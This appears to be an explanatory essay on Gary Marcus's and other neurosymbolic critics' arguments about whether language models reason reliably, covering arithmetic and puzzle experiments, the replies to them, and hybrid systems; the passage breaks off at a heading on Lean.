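# Gary Marcus and the neurosymbolic critics on whether language models can reason reliably

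## Marcus's argument: general rules and the limits of training data

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and author who taught at New York University and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. Since the 1990s he has argued that neural networks learn patterns tied to their training examples but do not reliably learn general rules. He is one of the best-known critics of the idea that developers can get the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT to reason reliably just by making them bigger.

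A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on examples. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. It produces its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM often does better if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought". Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to train models to write long chains of thought before answering. These are called reasoning models, and OpenAI's o1 was an early example.

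Symbol manipulation is the older way of computing, which applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra, logic and ordinary programs. Under the rule x = y + 2, for example, if y is 12, then x is 14. The rule also works for numbers nobody has tried, because y is a placeholder, and assigning it a value ("variable binding") works the same way whether or not the value is familiar. Marcus thinks dependable reasoning needs this machinery alongside neural networks, in what he and others call hybrid or neurosymbolic systems. His doubts are about pure LLMs, which run without code execution, a proof checker or other outside software.

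### The identity function

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) argued against a school of psychologists who hoped that neural networks would replace symbols in theories of the mind. He based his case on one of the simplest rules, the identity function f(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged.

Marcus used networks with ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units, with each input and output unit handling one binary digit. A network trained on all 1,024 possible strings copied them correctly. He then trained a network only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. When given ten 1s, it returned 1111111110. He varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the number of layers and the order of the examples, but the network still got odd numbers wrong.

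Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), reduced the puzzle to four digits. The examples pair 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000 each with itself. Given 1111, people answer 1111, but his network generally output 1110. He did not quite call this a mistake, since "the last digit is always 0" fits the examples as well as "copy the input" does. He objected that the network does not settle on the copying rule, as people do.

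The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard training algorithm. For the connection from hidden unit a to output unit j, the change in weight after each example is

Δw = η × (t − o) × o(1 − o) × h

where η is the learning rate, t is the target for unit j, o is what unit j actually produced, and h is the activation of hidden unit a. No other output unit appears in the formula. So nine output units can learn to copy perfectly and the tenth gains nothing from it. Its target was 0 in every example, and training pushed it towards 0 every time. The input side has a matching defect: the weight change includes the input unit's activation as a factor, so the connections leading out of a unit that is always 0 never change at all. The output units do share the hidden layer, but each still has to learn its own mapping from that layer. Marcus called all this "training independence".

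Marcus also tested whether the earlier failure occurred only because the last unit had never been exposed to a 1 in training. He first trained a network on the identity function using every string, including odd numbers, and then trained it to reverse strings using only even numbers. The network still did not generalize reversal to odd numbers.

Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist whose word-predicting network was one of the models being criticized, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, calling such failures "untroublesome". A cat that grows up without seeing horizontal stripes fails to develop neurons that respond to them, and a network without experience of a feature is in the same position. Elman thought the important ability for language was using a familiar word in a new place. The word "boy" never appeared as a direct object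 in his network's training data, yet after 10,000 training trials the network predicted it as a possible object of "talks to", because "boy" otherwise appeared in the same contexts as "girl" and "Sue".

Marcus answered that this was a different kind of task. Predicting that some human noun may come next is not a one-to-one function, in which every new input has its own new output. I think his argument is stronger on this narrow point, and that the string-reversal experiment is a fair answer to the cat example.

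But Elman had also shown how much a network without a rule can do by relying on similarity, and LLMs have since done far more in the same way.

### Transformers

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a design from 2017 that uses the same weights at every position and a single output unit for the token "1", rather than a separate unit for each position. Whatever a transformer learns about copying a 1 in the third position is therefore available in the tenth, so the 1998 diagnosis does not apply unchanged. A transformer can still fail to generalize, because it also receives information about each token's position, and the rule "the last digit is 0" still fits the training data.

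Critics of Marcus's drafts had already raised a version of this point. They proposed a tiny network, with one input unit and one output unit, that slides along the string and copies one digit at a time. Marcus granted that it would copy any string, but argued that it merely implements a symbolic program ("copy bit X", repeated until the string runs out), with the device that moves the network along the string performing most of the task. This is a reasonable point about theories of mind, but it weakens the example as evidence about LLMs. If reusing weights across positions amounts to building in some symbolic machinery, then transformers have some, and the identity function cannot show how much it helps them.

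In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing Marcus's argument directly, using mathematical proofs. They studied tasks in which a network trains on short programs such as "a=1; b=-1; print(a)" and is then tested on the same programs with variable names it has never seen. They proved that fully connected networks, an older type, fail however much data they get. They also proved that a wide enough transformer succeeds when the answer is a number, provided the training data are plentiful and varied. But large transformers fail when they have to copy the unseen symbol itself as the answer. Adding one trainable parameter to each attention head, the component through which one token draws on others, fixes this.

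So Marcus was right about the networks of 1998 and about plain copying, but wrong about transformers on one family of tasks. These theorems concern idealised networks and symbols that never appeared in training. But a commercial LLM has been trained on many examples of every digit, so experiments are needed to find out whether it applies a rule reliably.

### Multiplication

Marcus relied more on examples as the systems grew. His 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten limits of deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), including its need for large amounts of data and its poor transfer to unfamiliar cases. One of his clearest examples for LLMs is multiplication.

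In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) wrote that "47323 * 19223 = 909690029 and it shall always be," with "no partial credit for coming close". The schoolbook rule of multiplying digit by digit, carrying, and adding up the rows gives the exact product for any pair of numbers. An approximation based on similar problems gives a number close to the product, but even 909690028, which is off by about one part in a billion, is wrong.

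His evidence was MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85.16% of five-digit multiplications right, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT and 100% for a pocket calculator, which needs no training. MathGLM's accuracy also fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the model was generalising from similar problems in its training data and had never learned the multiplication algorithm.

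That result is now out of date, but small models that answer without writing out their working still behave much as he described. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several of them on 16,991 multiplication problems, the largest multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit one. Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers missed by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, that digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. These errors strongly suggest that the model was approximating.

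The strongest models do better. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models on 220 problems, apparently without a code tool but with up to 32,768 tokens of output. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, at lengths from 2 to 20 digits. Earlier, in April 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported that the leading models at the time stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication but failed at 15 digits. The two tests may differ in more than the models they tested.

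There are more than 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers. Models cannot get all of the roughly forty digits of a product right by relying on resemblance to remembered examples, so they must be carrying out some procedure, and Marcus's 2023 claim that an LLM "never" manages this no longer holds. Part of his claim still stands, though. GPT-6.1 Sol made three errors, on sums of 300 and 1,000 digits, and unlike a calculator, it gave complete wrong answers that looked just like correct ones.

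Mohsenvand also proved that if each step of a computation can read the earlier steps, as in a chain of thought, no finite set of tests can certify that the answers will be right at every length. The proof constructs models that pass any given test and fail later, but it does not show that any existing LLM is one of them. His alternative is a small network that reads three cells of a worksheet at a time while an ordinary program moves the view along. He checked all 2,446 possible views, so the system is exact at any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. The arrangement closely resembles the sliding window that Marcus classed as symbolic in 1998.

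Other work also traces the difficulty to the set-up rather than to neural networks as such. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that standard training does not lead a transformer to connect digits that are far apart, but that a model trained with an implicit chain of thought did learn those connections. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) reports that 321 parameters are enough for multiplication when the digits are arranged in a two-dimensional grid and the network processes them in local steps. The grid result gives Marcus some support, because he wrote in 1998 that the networks of the day lacked the innate structure to learn such functions, and here a person supplied that structure.

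A model that can run code can multiply with one line of Python, but it can still make mistakes in using the tool. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found this with addition in *AI-rithmetic*. They asked models for "just the answer" to sums of up to 100 digits, and accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually wrote a short script. It still erred occasionally, when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result. These results don't count against Marcus, who had allowed in 2023 that some kind of hybrid might well work.

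### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In March 2022 Marcus made the argument to a general audience in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus. He wrote that deep learning is at its best when "rough-ready results" will do. Nobody is hurt if a phone misses a photo of a rabbit, but in radiology or driving a single error can kill someone, and the dangerous cases are often the ones least like the training data. He cited a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road.

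His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given it a story about someone thirsty who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead." Another team, exploring GPT-3's use as a counselling chatbot, found that it would tell a suicidal user to go ahead. The second kind of failure matters a good deal. But both are hand-picked cases from one model, so they show that GPT-3 was unreliable, not how often it failed or whether its successors would.

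Marcus also addressed scaling, the practice of improving a model by increasing its size, training data and computing power. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models improve in a regular way as they grow. In the Nautilus essay, Marcus objected that these "scaling laws" measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as comprehension. He added that they are "mere observations that might not hold forever", like Moore's law, the long trend in chip production that arguably began to slow. Both objections are logically sound, but neither gives a reason to expect the trend to stop at any particular moment. For that, Marcus relied on then-recent results from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models had stopped improving on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

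Marcus emphasised the example of NetHack, a 1987 game that generates a new dungeon for every play. By his account, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by 3 to 1 at a competition in late 2021. He suspected that the symbolic program won because the dungeons were new each time, so a player could not memorise the board and had to reason about objects and their relations. He may be right, but a hand-written program also contains its programmers' knowledge of the game, and one contest is not enough to separate the two explanations.

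The essay's case ends with four reasons for hybrids, some of which have held up better than others. Marcus first argued that much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, and that relearning it all from scratch is wasteful. LLMs have weakened this argument, since they learn recipes and history from text. His second reason was that deep learning struggled with arithmetic, though the strongest models have largely overcome this for numbers of ordinary length. The third was that symbols are better for exact computation, relating parts to wholes, querying databases and formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. This remains the strongest of the four because it concerns guarantees, which better average performance does not provide. His last reason was that neural networks are black boxes. That is still broadly true, but it also applies to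 any neural network inside a hybrid.

Most of the dispute was about the title. Readers took "hitting a wall" to mean that progress was about to stop. About a month after the essay was published, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ridiculed it, after the company had demonstrated its image generator DALL-E. In March 2023, a year after publication, OpenAI released GPT-4, which was far more capable than GPT-3, and to the essay's critics this looked like a refutation.

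GPT-4 refutes the title of Marcus's Nautilus essay as readers understood it, but not the essay's central claim, which was that deep learning would be "only a tiny part" of what trustworthy AI requires. A more capable model can still be untrustworthy. Marcus was partly responsible for the misreading, because he also suggested that "we may already be running into scaling limits", perhaps nearing diminishing returns. He hedged this forecast about progress, but GPT-4 was evidence against it.

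Marcus defended the article on its second anniversary in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024). He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress", naming GPT-4 among other systems, but replied that the article had been about obstacles to general intelligence and "why scaling wouldn't be enough". He wrote that he would slightly soften the title to make clear that progress in some directions does not mean progress in all of them. Otherwise he judged the piece "right on the money" and went through it almost line by line, marking most of it "still true".

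Little on that report card could have been marked wrong. The claim that deep-learning systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors," for example, has no error rate or specific task attached, so it stays true of any system that sometimes blunders, however much the system improves. Multiplication was a better test because an answer is either right or wrong and anyone can make the problems longer.

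## The Apple experiments Marcus endorsed, and the replies

Marcus had mostly argued from individual examples of LLMs making mistakes. In October 2024 and June 2025, researchers at Apple published two sets of controlled experiments. He endorsed both as support for what he had been saying since 1998 about neural networks failing outside their training data.

### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a popular test of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. Its questions are public, so a model may score well because they were in its training data. To avoid this problem, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the questions into templates. They replaced the names and numbers with placeholders, gave each placeholder a range of values, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible (a total might have to divide evenly, for example). They then filled in each template 50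 times, producing 50 tests of 100 questions. Every version of a question took the same steps to solve.

They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

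The table gives the accuracy of five of the 25 models, in per cent.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

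The second column of scores is weak evidence for Marcus. Changing the numbers in the questions lowered some small models' scores, perhaps because the original questions had leaked into their training data, but it made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not statistically significant under the test that some critics prefer. They also emphasized how much each model's score varied across the 50 tests, but occasional mistakes are enough to produce that much variation. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, and a weighted coin that came up "right" 79% of the time would have one of about 4.

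Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, and did so for every model. Some of the clauses are ambiguous. One question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a pupil might reasonably think the donations should count. The researchers didn't test pupils, so nobody knows how many of these errors people would also make. But the kiwi question is clear enough, and so is one that gives today's prices and mentions that they were 10% lower last year. In that one, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices.

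In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, Marcus singled out this test as particularly damning. He wrote that nobody could build reliable agents on a foundation where a few irrelevant words can change the answer. The result supports his point about reliability, but it is weaker support for the researchers' hypothesis that LLMs are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. o1-preview lost 15 points while Phi-3-mini lost 63, which looks more like a weakness that varies between models than an ability they all lack.

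### The Illusion of Thinking

The second paper tested reasoning models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
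- **Checker Jumping:** n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a target arrangement, moving only the top block of a stack.

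The researchers mainly compared models with and without a long chain of thought, testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

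On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. In one chain of thought, Claude solved a two-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes three moves, and then went over the answer six more times. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on the largest ones both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy.

In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall abruptly at seven or eight discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs and none with nine. In River Crossing, the models began to fail at three pairs, which need 11 crossings, and Claude typically broke a rule by about the fourth crossing. Yet Claude was nearly perfect on five-disc towers, which need 31 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles because these are rarer on the web. This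 result fits Marcus's argument best, though outsiders cannot inspect the training data to confirm the explanation.

Two other findings attracted attention. The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most were well under the token limit. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt.

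Only the Tower of Hanoi half of the algorithm test shows models failing to carry out a known method. There, the prompt contained a procedure that generates the moves directly. For Checker Jumping it contained a backtracking search, which tries each possible move and undoes those that lead to dead ends. Working through that search by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself, so the model still had to find the answer.

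### Marcus's endorsement

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". He concluded that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms, and that a business cannot drop o3 or Claude into a complex problem and expect it to work reliably. He added that anyone who thinks LLMs are a direct route to the sort of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could transform society for the good is kidding themselves. But he expected LLMs to remain useful for coding, brainstorming and writing for at least a decade.

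Marcus's most practical point was that users who test a model on the Tower of Hanoi with four discs, and see it succeed, may wrongly conclude that it has learned a general solution.

Marcus also pointed out a weakness in the argument himself: many people fail at eight discs too. Critics soon added other objections.

### Output limits

The most popular rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short paper drafted mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen estimated that each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes about ten tokens, so an answer for more than 12 or 13 discs would not fit into 64,000 tokens. The Apple researchers later dropped towers of more than 12 discs.

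In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the rebuttal as an "error-ridden joke", since its creator had acknowledged that it began as one and early versions contained mathematical mistakes. Neither point refutes the corrected estimate. Marcus gave a better answer in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, where he granted that the token limit was a real problem for the largest towers but noted that eight discs need only 255 moves, or 2,550 tokens at ten tokens a move. He is right that the limit does not explain the collapse, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit.

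Lawsen's fallback argument is that the models stop early because long lists are tedious. Lawrence Chan (2025) found some evidence for this by rerunning the Hanoi test in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong. With nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. Stopping early to avoid a long list is a simpler explanation of the shrinking chains of thought than a "fundamental" limit on reasoning. But it doesn't make the wrong answer any more useful, and it doesn't explain the failures at eight discs.

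### How much slips can explain

The models may have understood the puzzle and just made occasional mistakes. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting every move right is p raised to the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Chance at 99.9% per move | Chance at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
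| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | almost 0 | 4% |

A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will fail the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi about two times in three. Such mistakes can explain why accuracy falls as the towers grow and eventually reaches zero. They can also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a model that knows the method but makes mistakes carrying it out gains little from seeing it again.

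But a constant error rate per move cannot explain why Claude's success rate fell so steeply. Marcus put it at less than 80% on seven discs and close to zero on eight. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate it should roughly square the success rate. If Claude solved seven discs 75% of the time, it made an error on about 0.2% of moves, and the same error rate would give 56% success on eight discs. But the first error at eight discs typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate nearer 2%. At that rate, Claude would have solved seven discs only about 8% of the time. On these rough figures, errors were about ten times as frequent with eight discs as with seven.

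A constant error rate per move also doesn't explain the early errors in River Crossing, or why Claude got past move 100 in Tower of Hanoi with ten discs but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, but this randomness didn't cause the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues switched it off for DeepSeek-R1, the model collapsed slightly earlier.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

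River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen and Chan both accused Apple of marking models wrong for failing to solve it. The original paper gave the boat's capacity as three for larger puzzles. But a commenter pointed to wording in the paper's appendix that suggested a larger boat from six pairs on, and Chan agreed that this was the more natural reading. If Apple used a boat that holds four, the puzzles were solvable and the paper's description of them was careless.

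Marcus did not answer this objection separately. He replied more generally that none of the four puzzles is likely to be perfect, but that together their results agree with dozens of earlier papers. Apple's answer is stronger because the revised paper leaves out the puzzles with six or more pairs, and the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution certainly exists. Removing the bad data therefore doesn't change the main result.

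### People fail too

Chan doubted that he could write out 1,023 Tower of Hanoi moves without an error. He said he would write a script instead, which by the paper's logic would mean he lacks generalizable reasoning.

Marcus replied that we build machines to do what people can't. Calculators don't make arithmetical errors, he argued, and AGI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. This is a good argument against trusting an LLM with a long calculation, but it doesn't help settle whether an LLM can reason, because most people would fail the same test.

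Iman Mirzadeh, who co-led the Apple study, gave Marcus a different defence of it, arguing that the models' process is "not logical and intelligent" because they failed even when given the algorithm. But people also lose their place when following written instructions, and Apple did not test any people. The failure at eight discs shows that these models were unreliable at long procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that they were not reasoning.

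### Writing a program instead

Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disc Tower of Hanoi. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others wrote one with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. A correct program encodes the general rule for any number of discs, so the models could express the rule even when they could not carry it out move by move. However, Hanoi programs are common on the web, so a model may have remembered one.

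Marcus answered first that code is symbolic, so these successes were a "huge vindication" of his case for combining neural networks with symbols. Second, he compared the models to a student who uses software in an exam meant to test understanding. The first answer is fair as far as pure LLMs go, but it limits the "knockout blow" to LLMs working alone. Chan asked why anyone should judge a system that way when chatbots such as ChatGPT already come with a code interpreter. The exam comparison would be more convincing with a puzzle whose program a model could not have memorised.

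Chan's broader complaint was that critics treat reasoning as something a system either has or lacks, even though people also rely on learned shortcuts. He thought it more useful to ask how far those shortcuts carry over to new problems. But he took seriously the criticism that LLMs are sensitive to wording, and cited Apple's irrelevant-clause test as evidence for it.

### Later tests

Neither Apple paper could control the training data of the models it tested. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Arizona State University, did so by training small models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation moved every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and the other shifted the whole string round by one position. The models learned to apply two operations in a row, writing out the intermediate string before the answer.

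The models scored 100% on combinations of operations seen in training, but 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations. In one case the new combination was the 13-place move done twice, which brings every letter back to where it started. The model wrote the intermediate string correctly every time, then almost always gave a wrong final answer. This resembles Marcus's 1998 identity-function result, except that this model used a chain of thought. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, sometimes adding or dropping letters to make four.

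This is good evidence that a chain of thought does not by itself give a model a general rule. But these models had seen only a handful of tasks, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proofs suggest that varied training data make a large difference. The models quickly learned the missing combination after a little extra training on it, about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models on the same tasks, but they acknowledge that they can't measure how much a real question differs from a commercial model's training data.

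Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) returned to Tower of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They solved the 20-disc puzzle, all 1,048,575 moves, with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. Ordinary software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other.

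If the model is right with probability p, its mistakes are independent and there is one rival wrong answer, then a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99.9% accuracy and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error over the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%.

The experiment also helps to explain the collapse in accuracy that Apple reported. When the models saw only the current position, their error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. The models included o3-mini, which Apple had also tested. This suggests that errors multiplied in Apple's test because the models had to keep track of a long solution in one go, rather than because individual moves became harder.

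This result partly supports both Marcus and his critics. An LLM applied a rule correctly in about a million different positions, which is hard to explain by memorised solutions. But the same model would almost certainly have failed on its own. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a conventional program passed along the positions and counted the votes.

Three follow-ups from 2026 do not show whether the newest models still collapse, because they came out by June, before the strongest models of late 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, but those models include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had already tested, and others from 2025. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, with no tools, and has them write down the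 position after every move. This separates choosing a wrong move from recording a right one incorrectly. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) analyses how features such as solution length limit what a model can learn about Apple's four puzzles.

Those models' success at long multiplication suggests that they would do better. Marcus had already accepted that bigger models might solve larger puzzles. He worried that nobody can tell in advance at which puzzle size a model will fail. Some of Apple's models managed six discs but failed by eight, and even a perfect score at ten would leave the same doubt about eleven.

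## Hybrid systems: how they work and what counts as one

Marcus gave his fullest account of what to build instead of pure LLMs in February 2020, a few months before GPT-3 came out. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, set out four steps towards "robust" AI, by which he meant AI that applies what it knows as dependably as an ordinary adult does:

- **Hybrid architecture:** neural networks do the learning, and symbol manipulation handles the rules.
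- **Knowledge:** the system stores general facts about cause and effect. If a bottle of liquid breaks, for example, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour.
- **Reasoning:** the system draws conclusions from those facts.
- **World models:** the system keeps a record of the things in a situation and updates it as they change.

The last step mattered most to Marcus. When asked where some clothes were after their owner had left them at the dry cleaners, GPT-2 produced "at my mom's house". A video game doesn't make this kind of mistake, because it stores each character's location and possessions and updates them after every move. Marcus predicted that AI systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". Later LLMs answer such questions easily, so either he was wrong or they have acquired something like a world model from text.

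His standard for calling a system a hybrid was much lower. He counted Google Search and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in which neural networks judge positions while a conventional search program explores sequences of moves. A system can therefore be a hybrid in Marcus's sense and still lack the other three things he asked for.

### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, proves geometry theorems like those set in mathematical olympiads. Given a problem in formal notation, a deduction engine applies rules of geometry repeatedly to derive every fact it can. If the theorem is not among those facts, a language model proposes a construction, such as an extra point, and the engine tries again.

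In a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the task might be to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the symbolic engine gets stuck, the language model might propose a point D halfway between B and C. The engine then derives that BD = DC. Since AB = AC and the two halves share the side AD, triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. The neural part supplied only the point D and the symbolic part did all the inference, so a useless construction would have wasted time but could not have made the proof wrong.

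The system fails if the language model never proposes the construction that the proof needs. It also depends on the translation of problems into formal notation. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) praised the silver-medal performance of AlphaGeometry 2 and its companion system AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But he called it "a kind of cheat" that people had translated the problems first.

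### LLM-Modulo

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, works on planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which an LLM guesses a plan and verifiers check it. If the plan fails a check, the verifiers can report one error, report all of them, or suggest a repair, and the LLM guesses again.

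Suppose block C is on top of block A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The loop might go like this:

| Attempt | The LLM's plan | The verifier's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put A on B, then B on C | Step 1 is illegal: C is on top of A |
| 2 | Put C on the table, A on B, then B on C | Step 3 is illegal: A is on top of B |
| 3 | Put C on the table, B on C, then A on B | Every step is legal and the goal is met |

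The verifier keeps a list of what each block is resting on. It checks that each move is legal before updating the list, and at the end it compares the list with the goal. This is a tiny world model of the sort Marcus wanted, and a person has to supply or approve its rules.

The guarantee covers only those rules. If block C is made of thin glass and breaks under the weight of two blocks, the verifier will still accept the third plan, because its rules don't cover breakage. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore describe an accepted plan as correct by the verifier's model.

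These hybrid systems use a separate verifier because LLMs were poor at checking their own work. In a test that involved colouring the points of a graph so that no two linked points matched, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected some correct ones.

An LLM paired with a verifier solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% of the same problems when the researchers disguised them by renaming the objects and actions. A verifier can reject bad plans, but it can't help much if the LLM rarely proposes a good one.

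The same group then gave an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, five hard sets of problems, with and without a verifier (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024, *Planning in Strawberry Fields*).

| Task | o1-preview alone | With a verifier | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, at least 20 steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes round a grid) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 |
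| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 |

Some of the improvement comes from having more attempts. If o1-preview had guessed afresh each time, with a 23.6% chance of success on every Blocksworld problem, seven attempts would have solved about 85% of them, or fewer if some problems were harder than others. The loop solved more than 85%, so the error messages probably helped. The same calculation for Sokoban gives 61%, well above what the loop achieved, so it provides no evidence that the error messages helped there.

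Two other results from the study weaken the simple case for hybrids. On the standard Blocksworld problems, which need at most 16 steps, o1-preview solved 97.8% with no verifier, while the best earlier LLM solved 62.6%. So better training achieved much of what Kambhampati had thought would need outside help. And Fast Downward, a conventional planning program with no neural network, solved all of the standard problems in about 0.12 seconds each. So the LLM may be unnecessary if somebody can state the problem exactly. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that real planning problems often don't fit the formats that conventional planners accept, and that an LLM can still suggest plans for them.

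### Models that write and run code

OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, both released in 2025, can write and run programs and use the output in their answers. The LLM determines what to compute and writes the code, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, executes it exactly. Marcus argued in a July 2025 essay, *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, that this supports the neurosymbolic approach.

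The interpreter reports an error if the program crashes, but it cannot check whether the program answers the user's question. In Apple's kiwi problem, a model that wrongly subtracts the five small kiwis could write 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, and Python would return 185 without an error, although the correct answer is 190. A code interpreter therefore prevents calculation errors, but the model must still interpret the question, choose the method and, as Bie and colleagues found with long sums, call the tool when needed and copy the result correctly.

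### Lean

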